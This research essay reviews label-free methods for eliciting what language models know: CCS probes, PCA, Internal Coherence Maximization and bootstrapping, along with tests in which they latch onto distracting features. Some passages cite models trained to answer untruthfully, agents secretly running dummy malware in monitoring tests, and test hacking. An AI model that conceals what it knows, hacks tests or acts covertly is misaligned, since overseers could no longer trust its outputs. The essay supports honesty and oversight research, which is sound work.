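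Probes trained on labels worked well throughout, so the information about the right answer was still in the activations, but it was no longer the most prominent. On a task about the topics of articles, though, the simpler methods still found the right answer on Chinchilla despite the added words, and CCS sometimes found the right answer and sometimes the distracting feature. Canavan and colleagues included CCS probes in their 2026 stress tests.

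In the Alice experiment, the probe may have found a representation of what Alice believes, which would matter because a belief obeys the same logic as truth. Or it may have found something much simpler, such as whether the last word of the prompt matches the word in Alice's stated opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the explicit-opinion experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The experiment with companies is better evidence for the first, since it had no stated opinion to match.

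### What the contrast pairs contribute

If the consistency loss does so little, a method without it should be nearly as accurate. Burns and colleagues had already tested one. They subtracted one normalised list of activations from the other in each pair and applied principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the direction along which data vary most. Sorting questions by their position along that direction gave 70.1% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Scott Emmons pointed out this small gap in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues, who cite him, found that PCA and CCS also agree on individual questions more often than two independent methods would. Emmons concluded that most of the performance comes from the contrast pairs, which isolate the difference the researcher cares about.

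PCA shares some of the ideas behind CCS. If a and b are the centred scores of the two texts along some direction, the variance of a − b is E[a²] + E[b²] − 2E[ab]. This is large when both scores are far from zero and have opposite signs, which resembles the confidence and consistency that CCS looks for. But the same is true of any feature that differs between the two texts, and the calculation does not refer to truth.

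In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes on Llama 2 7B with both losses and with each one alone. On film reviews, accuracy was 87% with both, 81% with the confidence loss alone and 60% with the consistency loss alone. On Amazon reviews, the figures were 93%, 94% and 67%. Besides preventing answers of 0.5, the confidence loss pulls the probe towards the most prominent features, because a probe of fixed length can only produce extreme outputs along directions in which the activations vary a lot. Truth is often one of these features when the contrast pairs are good.

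Roger's measurements support the same conclusion. A trained probe's CCS loss on new questions was sometimes above 0.2, which is the loss of a probe that returns 0.4 for everything. Trained probes with losses this high often rated the "Yes" and "No" texts both true or both false, but still gave the right answer on average. Their accuracy therefore cannot come from finding something that reliably obeys the consistency rule.

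For the relocation claim, this means that what makes truth prominent matters more than the loss. The formula for the loss is the same for every model, so the information that singles out truth must come from the model and from the people who wrote the prompts. The researchers supplied much of it by choosing questions with definite answers, writing pairs that differ in little except truth, and leaving out distractions such as Alice. Small changes to a prompt can also affect the result. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, telling Chinchilla to interpret each question literally improved the accuracy of the probes.

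Part of the model's contribution came from training on labels. UnifiedQA is a T5 model with additional training on labelled questions, and CCS scored 82.1% on it, compared with 71.5% on T5. The instruction-tuned T5 was also less affected by "Banana" and "Shed", which suggests that later training makes the intended answer more prominent. The 93.7% result from DeBERTa without fine-tuning is therefore the clearest support for the claim that pretraining is enough. But it comes from a single dataset about sentiment, a concept that people apply constantly in writing, so all three versions of the relocation claim predict it.

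### The reply that truth-like features are few

Burns had expected that a method like CCS might find the wrong truth-like feature. His plan for that case relied on his expectation that a model would have few such features. When a model reads a statement, it may be useful to represent whether the statement is true and whether a person would believe it, but it is seldom useful to represent whether Bill Gates in particular would believe it, unless the prompt mentions him. If there are few truth-like features, researchers could find one, search for another that does not correlate with the first, and continue until they had them all. Identifying the right one among even 1,024 candidates would take only 10 bits of information.

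Further constraints could then supply those bits without labels. Suppose two candidates remain, "what a person would say" and "what the model itself takes to be true". On questions that are too hard for people but not for the model, the first should give probabilities near 50%, while the second should be confident. "Banana" and "Shed" are not a serious problem for this plan, because the words have no logical relation to the rest of the text and a stricter test, such as one using conjunctions, should exclude them.

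Alice's opinion is harder to exclude. Farquhar and colleagues reply that representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitious people and many famous individuals would help a model predict internet text. Each set of beliefs is roughly consistent, so adding more rules of logic would not exclude it. The test on hard questions also assumes that the rival beliefs are an ordinary person's, so it would not exclude the simulated beliefs of a confident expert who is wrong.

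Roger repeated the search for 20 rounds, each time training a CCS probe whose direction had to be at right angles to the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, the first probe scored 92% and the second 91%. He estimated that picking out the right direction would take at least 20 bits, since combinations of these directions often work too. Burns answered that 20 directions need not be 20 different features, and that they are equivalent for his purposes if they all sort statements into nearly the same two groups. This is a fair objection, because only different sets of answers would bear on Burns's hypothesis, and counting directions does not show how many of those there are.

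Some evidence favours Burns. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) describes models trained to give untruthful answers in certain contexts. Probes trained on the models' middle layers in truthful contexts, including some trained without labels, generalised to the untruthful ones. These models therefore still represented the right answer when they gave a different one. But the researchers had chosen truthful contexts for training the probes, which already helped separate truth from other features they could have detected. Burns's own test needs questions that a model can answer and people cannot, and an independent way to check the answers.

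## Internal Coherence Maximization: choosing labels that predict one another

CCS requires little more than consistent answers within each pair, and any yes/no feature can meet that requirement. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the algorithm that Wen and colleagues introduced in June 2025, also requires that a base model be able to predict each label from all the others. Labels assigned by coin toss fail this test because nineteen tosses don't help predict the twentieth. Labels that mark correct solutions "True" can pass if the model already represents correctness in some form. Wen and colleagues offer this added requirement as their answer to Farquhar and colleagues' objection.

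### How ICM scores a set of labels

Let D be a set of labelled examples, where x_i is an example, such as Maya's problem with solution A, and y_i is its label, "True" or "False". The mutual predictability of the set is

P(D) = Σ_i log P_θ(y_i | x_i, D \ (x_i, y_i))

where θ stands for the model's weights and the backslash means "without". To compute one term, a program puts all the other examples and their labels in the prompt, adds x_i, and reads off the probability of y_i as the next token. This is few-shot prompting with the candidate labels as the examples. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the highest possible score is 0, which a labelling reaches if the model can infer every label with certainty from the rest.

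Marking everything "True" can also score well, since a long run of "True" in the prompt makes another "True" likely. ICM therefore counts contradictions as well. The researcher supplies a rule, and I(D) is the number of pairs that break it. For mathematics and factual questions, the rule is that two different answers to a question cannot both be true. For comparisons, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true. The full score is

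U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

Wen and colleagues start with α = 50 and lower it to 20 or 30 if the search rejects too many labels. At 50, contradictions lower U(D) very little. Although the formula counts each contradictory pair twice, a rise of 0.04 in P(D) offsets one pair. In practice, maximising U(D) alone left many contradictions, so the search also repairs them directly.

### Four statements about harmlessness

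To illustrate the score, Wen and colleagues use four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are short programs that check whether code works, and hacking them means passing the checks without completing the task. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label the statements, but statements 1 and 2 must have opposite labels, and so must 3 and 4, which leaves four labellings. The table compares three of these with the labelling that marks everything "True". The probabilities are illustrative, and α is 50.

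| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.95 | −0.205 | 0 | −10.3 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.80 | −0.893 | 0 | −44.6 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.60 | −2.043 | 0 | −102.2 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.96 | −0.163 | 4 | −12.2 |

The first labelling wins because it matches a familiar concept. If honesty counts as more harmless than lying, a model that has learned the ordinary meaning of "harmless" will expect correct code to count as more harmless than cheating. The third labelling marks both honesty and hacking tests as more harmless, which fits no common use of the word. The all-"True" labelling loses narrowly. If its probabilities were 0.97 instead of 0.96, it would score −10.1 and win.

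The second labelling reverses the first and is almost as systematic. Logical consistency does not determine which one is right, just as the CCS loss does not determine which of its two groups means "yes". ICM chooses between them using the wording of the statements. The model gives "True" a higher probability for statements 2 and 4 because it has learned from text how people use "harmless".

This advantage shrinks as labels become easier to predict from one another. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to two statements both being true, 0.4 to both being false, and 0 to a mixed result. Each label then follows with certainty from the other, so P(D) is 0 for both labellings and the score cannot choose between them. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, analyse a closely related score in which the model predicts each label only from the labels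 before it:

coherence(D) = Σ_i log₂ P_θ(y_i | x_i, labels before i)

If the model's predictions obey the rules of probability, this sum equals the log probability of the whole labelling. It is −0.74 when both statements are labelled true and −1.32 when both are labelled false, so the likelier labelling scores higher. Its negative is the number of bits needed to identify a labelling with the model's help, which is the −log₂ P(y*) in the earlier calculation of what the prior supplies.

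### The search

With 2,560 examples there are 2²⁵⁶⁰ possible labellings, far too many to score, so ICM uses a search modelled on simulated annealing, which accepts some changes for the worse early on to avoid getting stuck, and fewer later.

1. The program picks eight examples at random, gives them random labels and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks another example, which may already have a label. It strongly favours unlabelled examples that a rule connects to labelled ones, such as a second solution to the same problem.
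3. It gives the example whichever label the model finds more probable, given the current labels.
4. If the new label contradicts an existing one, it tries every permitted combination for the two and keeps the one with the highest score.
5. It calculates Δ, the change in U(D). If Δ is positive, it keeps the change. Otherwise it keeps the change with probability exp(Δ/T).

The temperature T starts at 10 and falls to 10 / (1 + 0.99 log n) at step n, with a minimum of 0.01. A change that lowers U(D) by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step and about a 1% chance at step 2,560.

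In the first version of the paper, Wen and colleagues illustrate a step with simple sums. The current labels mark "5 + 5 = 8" and "3 + 4 = 7" as true. The program picks "5 + 5 = 10", and the model labels it true, which contradicts the first label. The program compares marking the new statement false with marking "5 + 5 = 8" false. The second option makes the labels more predictable, so the program corrects the earlier mistake. It has to do this before the decision in step 5, or it could reject a correct new label because of a wrong old one.

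Starting with eight random labels is a compromise between labeling no examples and labeling all of them. With no labels, the model has only a zero-shot prompt and performs near chance. Giving every example a random label or a zero-shot prediction often leaves the search stuck in a poor solution. When Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong in a test on TruthfulQA with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy fell only moderately, because the search could replace the bad labels as it went on.

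### Results on three benchmarks

Wen and colleagues ran ICM on about 2,000 to 2,600 training examples per benchmark, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 base models on the resulting labels, and measured accuracy on separate test examples. They used the 8-billion-parameter model for GSM8K and the 70-billion-parameter model for the other two benchmarks. Accuracy in per cent was:

| Benchmark | Zero-shot | CCS | ICM | Training on benchmark labels |
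|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K solutions | about 48 | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 (golden) |
| TruthfulQA | about 60 | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 (golden) |
| Alpaca | about 50 | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 (human) |

On TruthfulQA, ICM recovered about 97% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and golden labels, about the same share as on GSM8K. The CCS scores are generous because they use the best layer and the better of the two directions for each benchmark. Labels from GPT-4o led to 81.9% accuracy on TruthfulQA, nine points below ICM, although GPT-4o had extensive post-training on human labels. On Alpaca, its labels led to 65.2% accuracy, almost the same as labels from human annotators.

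On TruthfulQA, ICM fell moderately short of golden labels with the smaller Llama model and came close to them with the larger one. We would expect this if the method brings out what the model already learned in pretraining. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a chat assistant and to guess bloggers' gender, but it did not find a preference for poems that mention the sun.

The researchers at first found the benchmark results "too good to be true" and looked for a mistake. They repeated the experiments from a file without the labels, and one researcher replicated the findings on a Claude 3.5 Haiku base model with separate code.

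### Noisy labels and contamination

Accuracy alone doesn't explain how well ICM labels work as examples in a prompt. Wen and colleagues randomly flipped golden labels until they were exactly as accurate as the ICM labels, then prompted the model with each set. The ICM labels led to substantially better results on all the benchmarks. The likely reason is that they match the concept the model already uses, including its mistakes. If the model consistently misjudges a certain kind of solution, a wrong label on one such solution agrees with the model's other predictions, whereas a random error contradicts them.

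The control does not rule out contamination, because a model that had memorised the benchmark answers during pretraining would also produce labels that predict one another. Wen and colleagues could not inspect Llama's pretraining data, but they give four reasons to worry less about this.

Near-chance zero-shot accuracy is weak evidence against leakage, given how much a 545-byte program improved Olmo3-32B. Wen and colleagues' chat assistant data was absent from Claude 4 Sonnet's pretraining corpus, but that is irrelevant to the Llama results. Their third reason is that they turned GSM8K and TruthfulQA into true-or-false tasks, a format that differs from the original data. But a model that had memorised "30" as the answer to Maya's problem could still use it to mark solution A. Their fourth reason is that Qwen models improve on some benchmarks even when the training rewards are random, which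 they attribute to leaked data, while Llama models do not. That makes leakage less likely for Llama but doesn't rule it out.

### Simpler methods come close

Wen and colleagues concluded that mutual predictability was the most important term, because removing the consistency rule often left the best results intact and mainly made runs less reliable. The rule was essential on Alpaca, where without it the search nearly always gave every example the same label. Fabien Roger, who joined the author list in the revised version of the paper, later commented on their forum post that follow-up experiments had made him "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". Another commenter, who was replicating the work, also gave more credit to consistency, and to the words that name the concept in each prompt, such as "truthfulness".

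In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, including Roger, published the follow-up, *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. They split ICM into five ingredients: random starting labels, reuse of the model's predictions, a preference for confident predictions, consistency, and mutual predictability. They built simple methods from the first four.

The simplest method puts a few examples with random labels in the prompt. Bootstrapping uses some of the model's zero-shot predictions as labels in an eight-example prompt, then uses the new predictions as labels in a longer prompt. To enforce consistency, a program compares the model's confidence in all the candidate answers to a question, marks the top one "True" if the model favours "True" over "False" for it, and marks the answers that contradict it "False". The table shows the performance gap recovered, with accuracy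 from golden labels as the ceiling and the model's accuracy before any examples or fine-tuning as the baseline.

| Method | In prompts | In fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

On Alpaca and GSM8K, fine-tuning on zero-shot predictions with enforced consistency nearly matched fine-tuning on golden labels, without any bootstrapping. This is surprising when zero-shot accuracy is close to chance. One likely explanation is that a base model favours "True" or "False" regardless of the example, and comparing candidates removes that bias, as normalisation does in CCS. The model can then rank the candidates well even if its individual labels are poor.

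Preferring confident predictions helped on TruthfulQA in the first round of bootstrapping but made little difference after that. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that mutual predictability may still contribute indirectly, since bootstrapping chooses each new label based on earlier ones and so tends to produce labels that fit together. Their results show that a method doesn't have to search for mutual predictability explicitly.

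Roger had also tried the idea on probes, looking for consistent labels that a probe could predict from one another. Early results were close to those of probes trained on golden labels. In later comparisons, this probe did about as well as CCS. Shrivastava and colleagues think both methods work because they favour directions that separate the examples by a wide margin.

The simple methods also use much less compute. Each ICM step requires a prediction for every label already in the set, so total compute grows with the square of the number of examples. ICM took hours to label 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on four H200 chips, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

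### Leaked answers, failed replications and larger training sets

The TruthfulQA result is less secure than the other two because the consistency rule used golden labels. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule in practice was stricter than "two different answers cannot both be true". It required answers to the same question to have the same label if their golden labels matched, and opposite labels if they didn't.

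One TruthfulQA question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its country's government. The candidate answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all have the same golden label, so the leaked rule allows only two labellings, all true or all false. Four answers have 16 possible labellings, so choosing one takes 4 bits of information, and the golden labels supply 3 of them. The rule as Wen and colleagues describe it would leave five labellings and supply about 1.7 bits. If the model recognises that London is wrong, the leaked rule labels the other three false, which is also correct. Running the experiments from a file without labels may not have caught this, because the examples' identifiers indicate which combinations of labels the rule permits.

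Shrivastava and colleagues also failed to reproduce ICM with its official code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had finished 256 examples. They confirmed with the original team that their settings were the same, and other researchers told them of similar problems. A label-free method can't stop at the peak, because finding the peak requires labels. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore used the ICM scores that Wen and colleagues published in their comparisons.

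Those scores may also be too low because the original prompts ended with a space. Llama models usually treat a space as the start of the next word, so they continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but with an extra space at the end they are more likely to produce a number. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy a little and accuracy with random labels by more. The low zero-shot accuracy was therefore partly due to the prompt, so it is even weaker evidence against contamination.

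The match with golden labels has been shown only for small training sets. The original experiments used roughly 2,000 labelled examples, and GSM8K and Alpaca have over ten times as many. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000, fine-tuning on golden labels gained around 10 points. The simple label-free methods gained less, usually nothing, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy. Nobody has reported ICM's performance at this size. The extra gain from golden labels suggests that the models learned something from the larger sets that they could not get from pretraining alone. It is also evidence against wholesale memorisation of the benchmarks, since golden labels would add little to a model that had already memorised the answers.

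### What random labels show about the base model

On Alpaca, a prompt with one randomly labeled example came within a percentage point of prompts with golden labels. On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, four randomly labeled examples raised accuracy by about 10 and 13 points over zero-shot prompting. These tests did not enforce consistency, so the leak in TruthfulQA cannot explain the gain there.

A random label gives no information about which answer is right, so the information that separates good answers from bad ones must come from the model's weights, the wording of the prompt or the unlabelled text of the examples. The prompt names the concept, as in "more helpful and harmless", but the name is useful only to a model that has already learned what it means. A single pair of responses is far too little text to teach a model what helpfulness is. So nearly all the information was in the base model's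 weights.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, had already measured what the examples contribute, using six language models and 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples per prompt. Replacing correct labels with random ones lowered performance by 0 to 5 points. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most settings, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when models predicted the label in the usual way. The examples helped mainly by showing the model what kind of text to expect and which words could serve as answers.

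Correct labels still carried some information. In one setting that Min and colleagues tested, performance fell by nearly 10 points when every label was wrong. On GSM8K, accuracy with random labels levelled off at about 61%, while golden labels in the prompt kept improving it up to about 68%. Bootstrapping closed most of that gap using only the model's own predictions, which suggests that much of the remaining information was also in the base model but harder to bring out.

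These results, along with the tests of random-weight networks on GSM8K by Vergara-Browne and colleagues, support the pretraining version of the relocation claim. The human-data and applied-concept versions remain untested, because neither team changed the models' pretraining text. The applied-concept version is more plausible for Alpaca than for GSM8K, since it is hard to see how a model would learn what people find helpful without training on text that contains their reactions. This is still a prediction, because nobody has run the retraining experiment for these benchmarks.

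Qiu and colleagues come closest to stating the relocation claim as a theory of ICM. They describe the supervision as "already embedded in the pretrained prior" and call the whole process, pretraining included, semi-supervised. They prove that, among methods that favour labellings with short descriptions, the one whose prior is closest to the process that generated the correct answers has the best guarantee on worst-case accuracy. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest prior available, but caution that the method with the best guarantee can still be less accurate than others on typical problems. The theorem also applies to any prior that is close enough, whether the model learned from people or from a simulator.

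One objection is that false beliefs, such as those in a conspiracy theory, can also be coherent. Qiu and colleagues reply that most such sets of beliefs contradict the pretraining data and so score poorly. This reply is weakest for errors that are common in the data, because a widespread and consistent misconception is easy to predict. The benchmarks here hardly test this reply. Shrivastava and colleagues describe their own conditions as idealised, with roughly equal numbers of true and false examples, a definite answer to every question, and no feature more prominent than the right answer. Canavan and colleagues argue that such datasets make label-free methods look better than they would in real use.

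## Tests in which the wanted concept is not the most prominent one

On the benchmarks above, the model readily used the concept the researchers wanted. Wen and colleagues built another test to show what happens when it doesn't. They imagined a reader who loves poems about the sun, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, and kept the pairs in which only one poem contained the word "sun". They counted that poem as the better one. The prompt asked only which poem was better, and ICM with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did no better than random guessing.

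Wen and colleagues designed the task to be impossible. ICM works from the poems, the prompt, the model and the consistency rule, none of which depends on the reader's taste. It would therefore produce the same labels for a reader who hates the sun as for one who loves it, even though every right answer would be reversed. If the labels are 70% accurate for one reader, they are 30% accurate for the other, so the average over the two is always 50%, however good the search.

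Searching for coherent labels does not solve this problem. A labelling could score well if the sun poem always wins, if it always loses, or if the poem with more rhymes wins, because the model might pick up any of these patterns from the other examples in the prompt. The only guidance is the word "better", and people seldom call a poem better because it mentions the sun.

Llama has certainly learned what the sun is, but nothing in the task indicated that this was the wanted concept. A prompt that asked which poem mentions the sun would almost certainly have been enough, although Wen and colleagues do not report trying one. In a blog post, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, they accept that there is "no way for our algorithm to discover that preference". Pretraining can teach a model many concepts, but information about which of them a particular person wants has to come from that person.

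### Naming the concept in the prompt

The obvious remedy is to name the concept, and Canavan and colleagues tested whether that is enough when a dataset also contains a more salient feature, meaning one that the model uses more readily to sort examples. Each method could use a base model, unlabelled examples of the hard task, and labelled examples of a much easier one, which was to judge statements that one number is larger than another. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

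| Type of method | How it works | Labels it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Zero-shot, few-shot with random labels, or bootstrapped | None |
| Label-free probes | CCS, PCA, or a probe with random values | Only to decide which end of the direction means "true" |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Ordinary training on the number comparisons | Easy task |
| Combined probe | CCS loss on the hard examples plus ordinary training on the easy ones | Easy task |
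| Ensembles | A weighted sum of 128 or 256 random probes or PCA directions | None, or the easy task's labels to set the weights |
| Ceilings | Few-shot prompts and probes with correct labels | Hard task |

Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapping instead of ICM, which takes far more compute. For the probes, they read activations from the layer where CCS worked best on ordinary GSM8K problems. Finding that layer requires labels, so the probes had a small advantage that a real user would lack.

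The first dataset paired a correct and an incorrect solution to each GSM8K problem and asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model whether the first was more correct. Canavan and colleagues then gave one solution in each pair, chosen at random, an irrelevant distinguishing feature. For the problem about Maya's pencils, the prompt might include a professor's statement that the answer is 18. Such statements lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Odd punctuation in the chosen solution, such as extra exclamation marks, changed most methods' accuracy by no more than 5 points, and putting the solution in the past or future tense changed it by no more than 2.

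Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's agreement did the most damage because it is the most salient of the three features. That is plausible, but they did not measure salience separately; they inferred it from the same loss of accuracy that it is supposed to explain. Unlike punctuation, a professor's answer to a school-level sum is also good evidence, in ordinary text, that the answer is right. A model that gives weight to the professor's opinion may be applying something true that it learned from human writing, in a dataset where the researchers had made that opinion useless.

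### Politics instead of accuracy, toxicity instead of explicitness

Two further datasets needed no added distractions. One of them, LIAR, is a collection of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement has a label for factual accuracy and another for political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, the answers from every method except ensembles of PCA directions still matched the political labels better.

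Political leaning may be easier to judge than accuracy, because it usually shows in the wording, whereas the accuracy of a politician's claim can depend on a budget figure that an 8-billion-parameter model never learned. Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, is a fairer comparison because sexual explicitness and toxicity are both visible in the text. The model was prompted to judge whether a comment was sexually explicit, and toxicity was the competing feature. For every method except bootstrapped prompting, the answers matched the toxicity labels about as well as, or better than, the explicitness labels.

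The exceptions do not solve the problem. PCA ensembles avoided the competing feature on LIAR but not on Civil Comments, and bootstrapped prompting did the reverse. Without labels, no one could have known which method to trust on which dataset.

A less formal example comes from the forum commenter who was replicating Wen and colleagues' work and regularly asked the system to explain its labels. On a set of everyday moral dilemmas, it described one group as restraint, self-care and keeping to principles, and the other as assertive, dutiful risk-taking. That is a real difference between the options, but not the difference between right and wrong. The commenter took this to mean that the method had found a major source of variation in the data. A model's explanation of its labels is weak evidence of how it chose them, but the commenter's interpretation fits the results on LIAR.

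### Rare cases and questions without a right answer

Canavan and colleagues also tested datasets in which nearly all the examples belong to one class, as when a developer searches an AI system's records for rare misconduct. If every training example is safe, the examples can't be divided into safe and malicious, so a method that looks for a prominent division can only find a different one.

Each sequence consisted of ten computer commands written by GPT-4o mini. In some sequences the model carried out a system administrator's task, and in others it secretly downloaded and ran dummy malware. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. Chance is 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, the only method to exceed 0.75 was the easy-to-hard probe, which does not use those sequences. Trained only on number comparisons,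 it reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but 0.67 with the smaller one.

Label-free methods did poorly here even on balanced data, which Canavan and colleagues attribute partly to distracting features such as length. The dataset also has a flaw that could inflate any method's accuracy. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones, so a method could identify some safe sequences by recognising that model's style.

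On GSM8K, training only on correct solutions made CCS and PCA perform much worse, as expected, but training only on incorrect solutions left their performance the same or better. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising, since the normalisation step should remove the information about truth in both cases.

The last test mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as a claim about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones, and scores in between to opinions, which have no agreed right answer. Canavan and colleagues measured this with

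relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

where G is the set of scores on GSM8K, P is the set of scores on political claims, Var is the variance and μ is the average. Suppose half the solutions score +1 and half −1. If every opinion scores 0, relative confidence is 0.5 / 0.5, or 100%. If half the opinions also score +1 and half −1, it is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5), or 50%. If a method merely tells the two subjects apart, giving +1 to all the mathematics and −1 to all the politics, it is 0%.

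With the 70-billion-parameter model, some methods reached an AUROC above 0.8 on mathematics, but none of the label-free or easy-to-hard methods reached a relative confidence of 60%. Their confidence was roughly the same on politics as on mathematics. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account of the study, explains that some methods had learned to separate mathematics from politics, while bootstrapped prompting had treated opinions as factual questions and marked all the politically liberal answers correct.

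One would expect this if the supervision comes from human text. The prompt ended with "I think this claim is", and a base model continues it as a writer might. People who write about gun laws are rarely undecided, so a confident continuation can predict what someone would write well, even though it is a poor guide to what is true.

### How far ensembles and easy labels helped

Ensembles resemble Burns's plan of collecting many candidate features, with labels from an easy task available to pick out the right one. Canavan and colleagues found that ensembles sometimes did better than the other methods, as on LIAR, but none was reliable across the tests. Other researchers had designed a normalisation technique to suppress distracting features, but it made no appreciable difference to CCS or PCA when the prompt included a professor's opinion.

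Easy labels can exclude only concepts that give wrong answers on the easy task, however large the ensemble is. For example, "true", "what most people believe" and "what a professor would say" all give the same answer for the statement that 51 is larger than 67. Thousands of such statements would not separate the three, and the differences between them matter most on hard questions.

Canavan and colleagues note that they tested no methods that fine-tune the model, and none of the kind in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They also note that their mixture of sums and political opinions is artificial, which is partly why some methods sorted the examples by subject. For unbalanced data, they suggest labelling the examples roughly with zero-shot prompting and then resampling them, but they did not try this. Their models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones. The easy-to-hard probe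 improved with model size, so a stronger base model might follow the named concept more closely, but these tests do not establish that.

### Errors that people share

If pretraining on human text supplies the supervision, a label-free method will tend to adopt the distinctions that are most prominent in that text, whether or not the developer wants them. People often remark on political leaning and toxicity, so the results on LIAR and Civil Comments fit this account, but they don't prove it, because nobody varied the pretraining data. The prompt alone can also make a distinction prominent. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, label-free methods separated film reviews by whether the prompt contained "Banana" or "Shed" rather than by sentiment, though the distinction between those two words is not prominent in human text.

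The more serious worry is a false belief that is as coherent as the truth and more prominent. Shrivastava and colleagues expect simple label-free methods to fail in applications where "consistent and salient human beliefs are wrong". Yet these methods do well on TruthfulQA, even though its questions invite misconceptions. The commenter who replicated ICM reports that, on this dataset, the system described one of its groups as myths and misconceptions, such as the belief that swallowed watermelon seeds grow in the stomach. The methods may do well here because people have often written about these beliefs as myths, so the pretraining text contains the correction as well as the error.

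Human text contains no corrections of errors that nobody has noticed. A benchmark can't detect these errors either, because the people who write its golden labels would share them. Success on TruthfulQA is therefore poor evidence about these errors, which are the ones that would matter most if a model knew more than its developers.

Human feedback has a related weakness. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. An agent that gives the answers people would judge true can earn the same feedback as an honest one. The theorem does not cover methods that read a model's activations, such as CCS.

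### Failure without a warning

In all the tests above, researchers discovered the failure by comparing the output with labels withheld from the method. Those labels do not exist in the applications that motivate label-free methods. Canavan and colleagues give the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. A method that had found the wrong feature would still return a complete and orderly set of verdicts, and its failure could go unnoticed until it had caused serious harm.

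A model's agreement with itself is not a safe substitute for labels. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) reports fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions about charts, using the majority of its own eight answers to each question as the label. On types of chart outside the training set, the model became more self-consistent but less accurate, though the size of the effect varied between runs. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "consensus trap" in label-free reinforcement learning.

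ICM can help show where true labels would be useful, because it measures how well each label can be predicted from the rest. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) used ICM to predict how people in 13 countries answer opinion surveys, with the country named in the prompt. Average accuracy across the countries was 71.7% with ICM labels in the prompt and 71.2% with the real survey answers. Accuracy was lowest for Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain. For each of these, Mahbub and colleagues supplied the true answers to four of the questions whose labels were hardest to predict from the rest, then ran ICM again. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by more than 30 points, to 70%. It reached only 42% when they supplied the true answers to four randomly chosen questions instead.

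Mahbub and colleagues attribute the weak results to countries being underrepresented in pretraining text. They did not measure this, and it is an odd explanation for Britain's result. Their experiment shows that a few well-chosen labels can supply much of what naming a concept leaves out. But low predictability identifies only labels that fit badly with the others, and a prominent error may fit very well. After the human answers were added, accuracy rose but the overall coherence score fell, so using that score to choose between the two sets of labels would have favored the less accurate set.

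## Training a chat assistant from a one-sentence description

In the poem test, the model could not tell from the word "better" that the sun mattered. An equally short description can be enough when it names something people often write about. To train a chat assistant, Wen and colleagues used a single sentence asking which of two responses is more helpful, harmless and honest. The only other material they gave the Claude 4 Sonnet base model was 5,000 prompts, each with two unlabeled responses. For comparison, they trained a second assistant on production-grade human labels, the kind Anthropic uses for its commercial models.

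### From the sentence to the assistant

ICM normally puts every labelled example in one prompt. An example from a commercial dataset can run to thousands of tokens, so 5,000 of them will not fit. Wen and colleagues therefore wrote a variant that uses fine-tuning instead:

1. The base model labels every pair.
2. A program applies the consistency rule. Where two labels conflict, the more confident one stands and the program changes the other.
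3. The program divides the pairs at random into groups called folds. For each fold, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on the labels in all the other folds, has that copy relabel the fold, and applies the consistency rule again.
4. It merges the new labels, fine-tunes the model on them and starts another round.

With ten folds, for example, each copy would train on 4,500 pairs and relabel the other 500, so a round would take ten fine-tuning runs. Leaving out one label at a time would take 5,000 runs. Each round keeps a label only if a copy that wasn't trained on it assigns the same one, which is a rougher version of ICM's requirement that each label be predictable from the rest.

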